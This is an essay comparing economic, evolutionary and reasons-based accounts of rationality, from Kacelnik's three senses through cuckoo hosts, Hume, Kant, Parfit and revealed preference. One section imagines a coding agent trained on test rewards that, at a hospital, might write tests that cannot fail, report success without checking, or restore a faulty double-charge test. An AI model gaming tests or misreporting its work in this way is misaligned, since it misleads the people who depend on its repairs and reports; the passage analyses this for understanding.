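# Economic rationality as a model of agents' goals, compared with evolutionary and reasons-based accounts

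## Three standards for calling an agent rational

An agent is economically rational if it chooses consistently, as if to get as much as possible of some quantity. The quantity can be anything, including money, sleep, other people's welfare or the number of bricks in the agent's garden. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a bird, a firm or a computer program. Economists worked the idea out for people, biologists borrowed it for animals, and writers on artificial intelligence later used it to predict what very capable machines would want and do. Biologists also have their own standard, under which behaviour is rational when it promotes the agent's fitness, roughly its success in passing on genes. Philosophers and psychologists usually call an agent rational when it forms its beliefs and aims in response to evidence and reasons.

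In a 2006 chapter, "Meanings of Rationality", the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses of "rational": PP-rationality, for philosophy and psychology; E-rationality, for economics; and B-rationality, for biology. He was writing about whether animals can be rational. According to Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (2024), Kacelnik thought this question had no definite answer while different fields used the word so differently.

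### What each standard judges

A belief is PP-rational if the agent formed it through a process of reasoning that responds to appropriate reasons, whether or not the belief is true. A careful conclusion from misleading evidence therefore passes, and a lucky guess fails. Veit points out that philosophers and psychologists also care about rational action, and he extends the concept to decisions. This wider concept is close to classical, or reasons-based, rationality, in which an agent forms beliefs, intentions and aims through reasoning that responds to evidence and reasons. The agent's goals then come at least partly from its own reasoning. Finding a failure requires changing the agent's reasons and seeing how it responds. For example, a doctor fails if she learns that the only trial she knows of for a drug was fabricated and keeps prescribing it with the same confidence. Another doctor could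 write the same prescriptions without failing if she had a second, sound trial in mind.

E-rationality concerns the pattern of an agent's choices, not how the agent arrived at them. Its basic notion is preference, a ranking of one thing above another. On the strictest reading, an observer learns the ranking from behaviour alone. Someone who takes tea when coffee is also on offer reveals a preference for tea. If the agent's rankings are consistent, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in the agent's mind.

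Most choices have uncertain outcomes, so economists assess them by expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a traveller gives arriving on time a utility of 10, arriving an hour late 4, and missing her meeting 0. The bus will certainly be an hour late, so its expected utility is 4. Her car has a 70 per cent chance of getting her there on time and a 30 per cent chance of breaking down and making her miss the meeting, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and she drives. A second traveller with the same options, who gives arriving an hour late a utility of 8, takes the bus and is just as rational. Under the economic standard, an agent's own preferences determine the goal, and there are no grounds for correcting them.

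Researchers sometimes assume a goal for the agents they study without noticing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a prize, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes a version for chimpanzees in which responders almost always accepted any offer above zero, whereas people tend to turn down low offers as unfair. The psychologist Keith Stanovich drew on findings of this kind to argue that humans are sometimes less rational than other animals. That conclusion follows only if each player's goal is to maximize their own share. A person who refuses every low offer because they care about fairness is acting consistently.

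An agent fails this standard, then, when its choices conflict. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a reply to Kacelnik and two colleagues, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) state the central requirement from a longer list of axioms: an agent that takes A when B is available may take B only when A is unavailable. This rules out less than one might expect. Someone who picks b from a menu of a, b and c, and then picks from a menu of c, d and e, cannot break the rule, because the menus have only one item in common. Someone who takes an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange over the apple on Tuesday seems to break it, but an economist can reply that Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are different goods. That reply is reasonable in a single case, but an economist who always makes it will never find an irrational agent.

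Even choices that really conflict are not always foolish. Berg and Gigerenzer adapt an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which a shopper prefers a to b and b to c but has no time to read a long catalogue, so he compares only the first and last items. If the catalogue opens with c and closes with b, he buys b, although a was also available. If the same goods are rearranged so that a comes first and c last, he buys a, although b was also available. His choices reveal a preference for b over a in the first case and for a over b in the second, but his method may still be sensible given what his time is worth.

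B-rationality concerns effects on fitness, which is how many copies of its genes an organism leaves compared with others in the same population. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so biologists also count the organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are, and call the total inclusive fitness. Natural selection sets this goal, whatever the animal wants. An animal fails to be B-rational if some other behaviour available to it would have served its inclusive fitness better in the circumstances in which its species evolved.

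It is hard to show that an organism maximises inclusive fitness, and Zilhão goes through Kacelnik's own list of difficulties. No organism can do so in every circumstance, so the biologist has to identify a situation that mattered in that organism's evolution. In practice, an experiment shows which strategy the animal prefers. A researcher who then assumes that the preferred strategy is the one that maximises fitness argues in a circle.

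An animal that consistently maximised inclusive fitness would by definition be E-rational, because it would be consistently maximising something. Kacelnik makes this point himself, and Zilhão replies that little follows from it. An animal could consistently maximise copies of its genes without choosing consistently among foods or nest sites. Experiments on birds, including Kacelnik's, have found choices that look inconsistent but may still serve fitness.

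### Means, ends and the word "classical"

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Someone who saves money to buy a boat because she loves sailing has sailing as her final goal. Economists take final goals as given. Biologists see hunger and parental devotion as means by which genes spread, even though an animal may seek food or tend its young for their own sake and has no notion of a gene. These are proxy goals, which an agent pursues and which correlated with fitness in the past but can stop doing so.

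Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether reasoning can correct a final goal or only the choice of means, and the argument has left the word "classical" with conflicting uses. John Searle used it for the view that reason deals only with means. In *The Classical Model of Rationality and its Weaknesses* (2002), he traced that view from Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means and never about ends, through Hume and Kant, to mathematical decision theory, which he regarded as its most sophisticated form. Searle described the model in order to attack it. Tuomela's (2002) review of Searle's *Rationality in Action* lists six assumptions of the model, including that an agent's primary ends are beyond rational criticism. Tuomela suspected that Searle was attacking a straw man, because he knew of no current philosopher who held all six. Zilhão, by contrast, uses "classical" for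 expected utility theory that makes no allowance for limits on time or computing power.

Both uses put "classical" on the economic side of Kacelnik's distinction. This report uses the word in a sense closer to that of *The questions of animal rationality* (2006), the introduction to the volume containing Kacelnik's chapter, where it describes reasoning processes modeled on those of humans. Classical rationality here means responsiveness to reasons, and the definition leaves open whether some of those reasons bear on ends.

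### A warbler feeding a cuckoo

The common cuckoo lays a single egg in another bird's nest. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs or young, and the hosts raise only the cuckoo. Reed warblers are frequent victims. Their own chicks leave the nest after 11 to 14 days, but a cuckoo stays for 17 to 20, and throughout that time the warblers bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood.

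Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how a cuckoo chick gets enough food from its hosts. Large size alone was not enough, since single blackbird or song thrush chicks were not fed adequately. Reed warbler parents adjust how much food they bring according to the open gapes they see and the calls they hear. A lone cuckoo has only one gape, but it compensates by calling so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. Parents with natural broods brought more food when they heard recordings of a cuckoo or a whole brood, but not when they heard a single reed warbler chick.

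By the biological standard, the feeding is a failure. The chick carries none of the warblers' genes, and it has just destroyed the eggs or nestlings that did. Reed warblers do sometimes desert a cuckoo before it can fly. A biologist also has to decide whether to judge the feeding in this nest or the general rule behind it. Rejection carries a risk too, because a bird that rejects strange-looking eggs will sometimes reject one of its own. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, concluded that hosts' acceptance probably reflects a mixture of evolutionary lag, in which defences have yet to evolve, and equilibrium, in which better defences would not increase the hosts' reproductive success. Where the equilibrium holds, "feed whatever begs in your nest" may be a good rule overall, even though it fails badly in this nest.

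An economist may see nothing irrational in this behavior. A bird that always feeds the louder nest fits a utility function that assigns higher numbers to giving more food for louder begging, and it need never reverse a choice. Feeding rates don't show whether real warblers are that consistent, because they are not choices from overlapping sets of options. Even if warblers are consistent, that would not save their young. Berg and Gigerenzer call consistency rules like these content-blind, because one can apply them without knowing what the options are or what the agent needs.

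The classical standard hardly applies to the warbler. If enough begging triggers feeding, the bird need not have any belief about whose chick it is, so there need not be any bad reasoning to criticise. Even desertion fits this explanation, since *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* (2006) reports that the warblers which abandoned a cuckoo did so without specifically recognising it as a parasite. Human parents who took home the wrong baby from a hospital, by contrast, would hold a false belief, and a blood test would give them a reason to change it.

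The effect of a cuckoo chick's begging calls also depends on which species hears them. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback experiment in which cuckoo calls did not make barn swallows, an uncommon host, bring more food, and the males brought less. The researchers had expected the opposite. To say what will set off an animal's behaviour, we need to know what it responds to, not only that selection shaped it.

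### A coding agent where no tests exist

Veit concludes that there is no one true theory of rationality and that researchers should pick the concept that suits their purpose. This seems right for sorting out a debate about animals. Someone who has to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do next is less free to choose, because the standards lead to different predictions.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on many small repair jobs. The agent is a language model (a program that produces text, including computer code) that can also open files, run commands and edit software. Each job comes with automated tests, short programs that check whether the repaired code gives the right results. When the tests pass, the training procedure issues a reward, in effect a score, and adjusts the model to make whatever it did more likely. A hospital then buys the finished agent, and the staff ask it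 to stop their billing program from charging some patients twice. The program is thirty years old and nobody ever wrote a test for it.

An economist would ask which utility function fits the agent's choices so far. Several do, because working software, passing tests and satisfied users nearly always went together in training. The economic standard cannot determine which of these the agent was pursuing, but it can predict what an agent with a given goal would do. An agent whose final goal is working software will look for the fault, and may write tests as an instrumental goal. An agent whose final goal is passing tests also has a motive to write some, but tests that cannot fail would serve its goal best.

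A biologist would ask what behaviour training selected for, treating reward as the equivalent of fitness, and which cues now trigger that behaviour. On this view, the agent may have a set of habits that used to precede a reward rather than a single goal. For example, it may make a small edit near the line that the complaint mentions and report success when no error message appears. The habits continue without the tests, much as the warbler keeps feeding. How well they serve the hospital will depend on how closely its old program resembles the training jobs.

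The classical standard judges an agent by which reasons it responds to. The absence of tests is evidence that a repair could be wrong without anyone noticing. An agent that responds to this evidence will compare its results with past bills and tell the staff what it could not check. Suppose the finance office then explains that some of the double charges are correct, because those patients had two treatments on one day. The agent should stop trying to remove every duplicate and look for the mistaken ones. An economically rational agent that aims to satisfy the staff would do the same. One that aims to pass tests would have no cause to, unless the explanation changed which tests it could pass.

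These descriptions can overlap, since training might give an agent one steady goal and considerable skill in reasoning about how to reach it. But changing the job could help tell them apart. Suppose the project contains a single faulty test, which passes only if the program charges twice. An agent that pursues passing tests will restore the double charge, and an agent that runs on habit probably will too, because its training taught it to act on failing tests. An agent that responds to reasons will see that the test contradicts the request and say so. Now suppose the faulty test is in a place where no training job ever kept one, and the agent is told only that a test exists somewhere. The agent that pursues passing tests has a reason to look for it, while the agent that runs on habit probably will not.

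## Rationality as responsiveness to reasons, from Aristotle to the present

A coding agent that rejects a faulty test because it contradicts the hospital's request has reasoned well about means, but its end came from the request. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can also correct an end. If it cannot, classical rationality permits any final goal that economic rationality permits, and the two standards differ only over how an agent should form its beliefs and plans. If it can, some final goals are mistaken, and an agent that reasons well enough might discover that it has a mistaken goal.

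### Aristotle, Hume and Kant

Searle traced the claim that we deliberate only about means back to Aristotle, who supported it with examples in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They start from the end and ask what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until they reach something they can do now. If they reach a step that is impossible, such as one that requires money they cannot get, they give up.

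But Aristotle thought ends could be criticized too. In his view, each person wishes for what seems good to them, but a good person judges correctly what is good, much as a healthy body is the right test of which food is wholesome. Others go wrong mostly because pleasure seems good to them when it is not. A good choice therefore needs right desire as well as true reasoning. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is also broader than the English word. It covers whatever contributes to an end, including what the end consists in. Someone who wants to live well, for example, has to work out what living well would be, which is hardly a choice of means in the ordinary sense.

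Hume gave reason a much smaller role in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). It can trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts, but only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Learning that one thing causes another will not move him if he is indifferent to both. Reasoning alone therefore never produces an action. Hume inferred that it cannot prevent one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason produces none. When people describe a struggle between reason and passion, he thought, they are mistaking a calm passion, such as kindness to children, for reason.

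Hume also argued that a passion, which for him includes any desire, cannot be false, because unlike a belief it does not represent the world as being a certain way, any more than being thirsty does. People may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they act on it by means that will not achieve their end, but even then the mistake is in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. Where there is no such mistake, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or one's own lesser good to one's greater. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

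Like Hume's account, the economic standard allows any ends, but it also requires a person's preferences to be consistent. An economist will call someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X irrational, even if that person has no false beliefs and chooses effective means. A follower of Hume will find it easy to accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

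Immanuel Kant, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that the commands of reason are of two kinds. A hypothetical imperative, such as "If you want to keep your teeth, see a dentist", applies only to people who have a certain end. A categorical imperative applies to every rational being, whatever they want. Its first formula requires us to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that we could also will to be a universal law. Kant's example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get money by making one. So he cannot will both his rule and its universal adoption. This too tests consistency, but it compares his rule with a world in which everyone follows it, whereas an economist compares his choices only with one another. Another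 formula, which *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes, requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", which on this view gives everybody at least one end they have to respect.

### Does a rule about means need a rule about ends?

Most philosophers on both sides agree that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argued that taking the means to our ends cannot be reason's only requirement.

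Korsgaard's argument starts from the thought that a rule can guide someone only if that person could break it. Her later lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) considers what it means to tell a woman with a bad tooth that she ought to see a dentist. On the view Korsgaard rejects, it means only that the woman would be moved to go if she understood that going would serve her end. If she seems to understand this but stays at home, a defender of that view will say either that she has misjudged the facts or that she does not really want the end. If she has misjudged the facts, she is like a person who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. That person is mistaken about what is in the glass, but nothing is wrong with her will. If the woman does not want the end, she has no reason to take the means to it. On this view, then, neither she nor anyone else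 could break the rule.

Her staying at home is a failure only if she is still bound to the end of having healthy teeth when her fear of the drill is stronger than her wish for healthy teeth. The strength of her desire cannot bind her to that end, because at that moment her strongest desire is to stay away. So she must have a reason to pursue it that does not vary with her desires. Korsgaard concluded that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. She traced both requirements to the agent's autonomy, the capacity to give laws to oneself.

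Wallace (2001) called this approach extremely ambitious because it implies that merely choosing something commits a person to the moral law. A burglar who plans to enter by an upstairs window but leaves his ladder at home is a problem for it. He seems to have failed as a planner, even though he may have had no good reason to burgle the house.

Stephen Finlay drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Against All Reason?*. He argued that a norm of taking the means to one's ends would have to be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow but could also violate. He found that none of the versions proposed by Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard met both conditions, and suggested that reason contains no such norm. Reasons to take the means to an end would then come from the desire for the end. Korsgaard's argument therefore does not force a Humean to accept that there are ends that reason requires,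 though it does challenge a Humean who wants to call the woman with the toothache irrational.

### Internal and external reasons

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1980), Bernard Williams restated Hume's position as a claim about reasons for action. An agent has an internal reason to do something if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to decide to do it. An external reason would hold whether or not such deliberation could lead to that decision. Williams took his example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family said that he had a reason to enlist anyway, they would be claiming that he had an external reason.

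Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain someone's action. The family's history cannot by itself explain why Owen would enlist, because he has known it all his life and it does not move him. He would have to come to believe that it gives him a reason, and his family must think that he would believe this, and be moved by it, if he deliberated correctly. But Williams held that deliberation has to start from a motivation the agent already has. If Owen could get from his present motivations to enlisting, the reason was already internal. If he could not, Williams did not see what "correctly" could mean. The family may call Owen selfish or disloyal, but they should not say that he is overlooking a reason.

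On this account, an agent's reasons can differ from what he feels like doing. Williams denied that a person who wants gin has a reason to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. He also counted imagination as part of deliberation, and someone who vividly imagines an outcome may lose a desire for it or acquire a new desire.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon rejected the assumption that deliberation has to start from a motivation. For Scanlon, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and people can fail to see that it does. Strong evidence is still strong when a juror is unmoved by it, and a person unmoved by someone else's pain may likewise be failing to see a reason. The argument depends on whether seeing that a consideration counts in favour of something can itself be a step of reasoning, and Williams would ask what distinguishes it from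 a change of heart.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, sided with Scanlon and called the opposing positions desire-based and value-based theories. They usually recommend the same acts, because people mostly want things that are worth having, but they explain those acts differently. If I help a stranger, a desire-based theory traces my reason to my wanting to help, whereas on Parfit's value-based theory my reason is that the stranger needs help, which is also my reason for wanting to. Parfit thought the deepest disagreement was over reasons for having desires, since a desire-based theory allows them only when one desire serves another. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he discussed Korsgaard's example of a woman so depressed that she cares about nothing. She could still believe that she had a reason to do something, because she would later regret not doing it.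 Williams could accept that she believes this, but he would add that the belief is true only if sound deliberation could connect the act with some motivation that her depression has not destroyed.

### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who makes no factual mistake and still prefers something for no reason. The man cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to pain and pleasure on any future Tuesday, so he chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only an arbitrary division of the calendar.

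We can easily write down a utility function for him. Suppose we score pains from 0 to 100, and the utility of a pain is minus its score, except on Tuesdays, when it is 0. An agony of 90 on Tuesday then has a utility of 0, and a mild pain of 2 on Wednesday has a utility of −2, so he chooses the agony. Even a 50 per cent chance of the mild pain has an expected utility of −1, so he will accept certain agony on Tuesday to avoid it. He can rank every pair of prospects this way, and his rankings are never circular.

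An economist could exploit the man as Parfit first described him, because once Tuesday arrives, he cares about that day's pain in the normal way. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back, leaving him with his original appointment and less money. But we can remove this weakness by supposing that he stays indifferent during Tuesdays as well. His preferences then agree from one day to the next and pass a consistency test.

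But he counts as consistent only if we treat Tuesday's pain and Thursday's as different options, like Monday's apple and Tuesday's. Otherwise he is inconsistent, because he picks 90 over 2 when the 90 falls on a Tuesday and 2 over 90 when both pains fall later in the week. An economist who treats the two days' pains as the same option must say that the day makes no difference worth caring about, which is already a claim about reasons. John Broome made the general point in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and the economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that we can't judge choices inconsistent by looking only at the choices themselves.

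The man has a reason not to choose the agony, because it will be worse, and it is irrelevant that it will fall on a Tuesday. "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational," Parfit wrote. But he did not object to odd preferences in general. A man who chose the worse pain as a penance, or to toughen himself, would have a reason. Parfit also saw nothing irrational in loving cold showers, and he called the wish for parsley on the moon, an example of Thomas Nagel's, an excellent whim.

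Parfit objected to drawing an arbitrary line. Another of his imagined men cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because to him the three weeks count as only one and a half. A third man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Nobody is quite like this, but many people do care less about pain simply because it is further off. Parfit thought the imaginary cases were cruder versions of attitudes we already have.

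Some Humeans reply that nobody who knew all the facts and thought clearly would keep such a preference. Parfit answered that if "thinking clearly" partly means not having preferences like this, the Humean has conceded that they are irrational. Otherwise, the reply is a prediction about psychology and might be false.

Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), went further and denied that the man is irrational at all. She argued that if we imagine him in detail, his preference looks strange but not foolish. If he really remains indifferent during Tuesdays, he may feel the pain as a trained monk feels hot coals, with a calm detachment that keeps him from suffering in the ordinary way.

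Richard Yetter Chappell answered Street in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In Street's example, pain feels different to a man called Indy on Tuesdays, and he stops minding it. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he no longer minded pain. So he may simply be avoiding suffering, like the rest of us. To separate that motive from indifference to suffering because it falls on a Tuesday, Chappell offered him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine. The machine also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so his detachment never starts. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would, Chappell thinks, make him as irrational as Parfit said.

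Chappell is right that Indy had seemed reasonable largely because he was calm. But a determined Humean can let Indy pick Tuesday and still ask what he has got wrong. Chappell answers that the choice is intuitively irrational, and nearly everyone will feel that it is. Street had argued in an earlier paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), that natural selection shaped feelings of this kind. Animals that neglected their safety one day in seven would have left fewer young, so we would find Indy's indifference absurd even if there were no truth about reasons for it to violate. This weakens the intuition as evidence but does not show that it is false, since selection also favoured animals that could accurately see real dangers, such as the edge of a cliff.

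### Reasons and coherence

People often use "rational" to mean two different things. Korsgaard, in *The Activity of Reason*, distinguished rational principles, such as the rules of logic, from reasons, the particular considerations that count in favour of a belief or an action. Like the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, a person can follow principles that keep her attitudes consistent and still fail to respond to the reasons she has.

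Parfit observed that it can also be rational to do something one has no reason to do. Hotel guests who wrongly think the building is burning, for example, may be acting rationally if they jump into the canal. He took reasons to depend on the facts and rationality to depend on the agent's beliefs. Anyone who defines rationality as responding correctly to reasons has to explain this case. Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), counted only the reasons available to the agent, which her evidence determines. Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), counted only the reasons she possesses, which requires her to be in a position to know the relevant fact and to know how to use it. On either account, a hotel guest who has heard an alarm and people shouting "fire" has reasons to jump, even if both were part of a drill that nobody told her about.

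Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), looked instead at how an agent's attitudes fit together. One of his requirements is that a person who believes she ought to do something intends to do it. A guest violates this requirement if she is convinced that she ought to jump but does not intend to. She could satisfy it equally well by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. Another guest might believe, on no evidence, that the hotel staff are poisoning the water, conclude that he ought to drink only from sealed bottles, and intend to do so. He satisfies Broome's requirement, but Kiesewetter and Lord would say that he went wrong in believing that the water was being poisoned.

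They can also explain much of what is bad about incoherence without a separate rule against it. The guest who believes that she ought to jump but does not intend to has mishandled a reason, whether or not her evidence supports the belief. If it does, she is ignoring a strong reason to jump, and if it does not, she is holding a belief she should give up.

Niko Kolodny, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), doubted that we have any reason to be coherent as such. If coherence gave the man with the water a reason to buy bottles because he believes he ought to, he could create reasons out of nothing by believing nonsense. If it gives him a reason only to do one or the other, either buy the bottles or drop the belief, then it adds nothing, because his evidence already favours dropping the belief and nothing favours buying the bottles. Kolodny thought that the pressure the man feels to buy them comes from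 the reasons he thinks he has. Broome believed that we do have reason to meet the requirements of rationality, but admitted that he could not prove it.

Inconsistency may not always be a fault in desires. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, can be appropriate. A woman competing with a close friend for a prize might both want him to win and want him not to, with good grounds for each desire. Economists can allow for this while she is deciding, but they will still want a ranking that settles what she chooses.

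### Evidence and belief

Reasons for belief are less controversial than reasons for ends. A person believes on the evidence when they are as confident of something as their evidence supports, and are that confident because of the evidence. A man who has strong evidence that his train is late, but believes it because of his horoscope, meets the first condition but not the second.

Bayes' rule gives a formula for changing one's confidence when evidence arrives. If H is a hypothesis and E is some new evidence, then

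P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H), called the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability after. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose a hotel has a fire on one night in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 95 per cent of nights with a fire and on 2 per cent of nights without one. Over 100,000 nights there will be about 100 fires, and the alarm will sound for 95 of them. It will also sound on 1,998 of the 99,900 nights without a fire. A guest who wakes to the alarm should therefore put the probability of a fire at 95 / (95 + 1,998), or about 4.5 per cent. She then smells smoke, which happens on 60 per cent of nights with a real alarm and 1 per cent of nights with a false one. That leaves about 57 real fires and 20 false alarms, so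 the probability rises to about 74 per cent. She now has good reason to leave the hotel, but perhaps not yet to jump into the canal.

Bayes' rule specifies how she should revise her confidence, but not how confident she should be at the start. A nervous guest who initially thinks a fire is as likely as not will be 98 per cent sure of one as soon as the alarm sounds. A guest who is certain that hotels never burn will remain certain while the corridor fills with smoke, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Both have followed the rule, so to criticise them we have to appeal to something outside it, such as the record of past fires. A Bayesian who accepts any starting point is in much the same position as an economist who accepts any goal.

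Thomas Kelly argued in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique* (2003) that evidence matters even to people who have no desire for true beliefs on the subject. He was responding to philosophers who treat good reasoning about the facts as a way of taking the means to an end. I may have no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if I come across strong evidence that he was, I have strong reason to believe it. A general wish to know the truth can't explain this, because there are truths I would rather not know. If someone tells me how a film ends just before I see it, I have evidence about the ending, even though my goals would be better served by not believing him. Kelly accepted that my goals can determine which questions I look into, but denied that they determine what the evidence supports.

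Parfit thought that this kind of reason helped his case about ends. Some philosophers find it mysterious that anything could give us a reason to care about something, whether or not we already do. In the interview, he replied that if there can be no reasons for caring, there can be none for believing either, and we might as well give up philosophy and science. Kelly's examples make the comparison harder to dismiss, since they suggest that at least some reasons apply to us regardless of what we want.

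However, a Humean can accept all of Kelly's examples without accepting that there are reasons for ends. Beliefs answer to evidence because they represent the world and can be false, but Hume argued that desires represent nothing. To get from reasons for belief to reasons for ends, Parfit needs to show that agony gives us reason to avoid it in something like the way that smoke gives us reason to believe there is a fire. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays would deny this, though he may judge evidence as well as anyone and knows exactly how much the operation will hurt.

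## Rationality as consistent choice: economics from the 1930s

Economists stopped judging people's ends half a century before Parfit imagined a man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". According to Howson's *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

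Most English-speaking economists of the time said that they studied the causes of material welfare. Robbins thought this definition wrongly excluded services such as an opera dancer's, which are scarce in the same way as a cook's. Someone who lacks the time to get enough bread and sleep faces an economic problem, and so does someone who lacks the time to master both philosophy and mathematics. For Robbins, economics is "entirely neutral between ends", whether they are noble or base.

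Critics had accused economists of assuming that everyone is selfish. Robbins answered that the people in economic theory could be egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, and were most likely a mixture. A shopper who pays slightly more for bread because he cares about his baker's happiness fits the theory as well as one who always buys the cheapest loaf.

In the second edition, published in 1935, Robbins answered the charge that economists assume people are rational. He said that economists do not assume people are rational in the sense of ethically appropriate, but that some of their models do assume people are consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person whose choices broke this rule could still gain by rearranging their own purchases, which Robbins called "internal arbitrage". He regarded perfect consistency as a simplification, like perfect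 foresight. People's aims often conflict, as when they want consumers to get as much as possible of what they ask for but also want tariffs that keep imports out. Robbins also allowed for people like the shopper with the long catalogue, who have better things to do than compare every good with every other.

Robbins still thought economists needed some psychology. In his view, we cannot understand choice without supposing that people have purposes and valuations, which nobody can observe from outside. A few years later, Paul Samuelson tried to do without them.

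### Reading preferences from purchases

The historian of economics Wade Hands describes the change in three stages. Early neoclassical economists thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction. In the 1930s their successors used utility only to rank options, so an option with a utility of 10 ranks above one with a utility of 5 but is not twice as good. Samuelson began the third stage in 1938, though it became a distinct approach only in the 1950s.

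In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson complained that even the latest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had admitted that they could not learn about utility by introspection, and he doubted that they could learn how much of one good a person would give up for another that way either. He proposed to start instead from what people buy at given prices.

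Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is the rule that Berg and Gigerenzer state, applied to shopping. Under the axiom, a shopper who buys basket X when she could afford basket Y may buy Y only when she cannot afford X.

The following shopper breaks the rule. On her first visit, a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. She spends 10 on 2 loaves and 4 cheeses, although 4 loaves and 1 cheese would have cost only 6. On her second visit, a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1. Now she spends 9 on 4 loaves and 1 cheese, although her earlier basket would have cost only 8. If she always likes having more of both goods, her first choice implies that she strictly prefers the basket she bought, because she could have bought the other one, added some more of each good, and still spent less than 10. By the same argument, her second choice implies that she strictly prefers the other basket. No utility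 function can represent both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, which is enough when there are two goods. With three goods, a shopper can choose one basket over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first, without any two of her purchases conflicting. The table shows what three baskets cost at three sets of prices. The numbers in brackets stand for loaves, cheeses and bottles of wine.

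| Prices | Basket 1 (1, 2, 0) | Basket 2 (0, 1, 2) | Basket 3 (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 4, her choice | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 5 | 4, her choice | 3 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 | 4, her choice |

A shopper might pick basket 1 over basket 2, basket 2 over basket 3, and basket 3 over basket 1 without ever reversing a direct comparison. This can happen if, whenever she buys a basket she rejected on another occasion, she can't afford the one she chose over it. Forbidding direct reversals therefore doesn't rule out cycles, so in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length.

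Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could know what a person would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat dropped this assumption and asked what a finite list of purchases could show (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It is slightly weaker than Houthakker's condition and forbids a chain of purchases in which each basket cost at least as much as the next one would have, and the last cost strictly more than the first would have.

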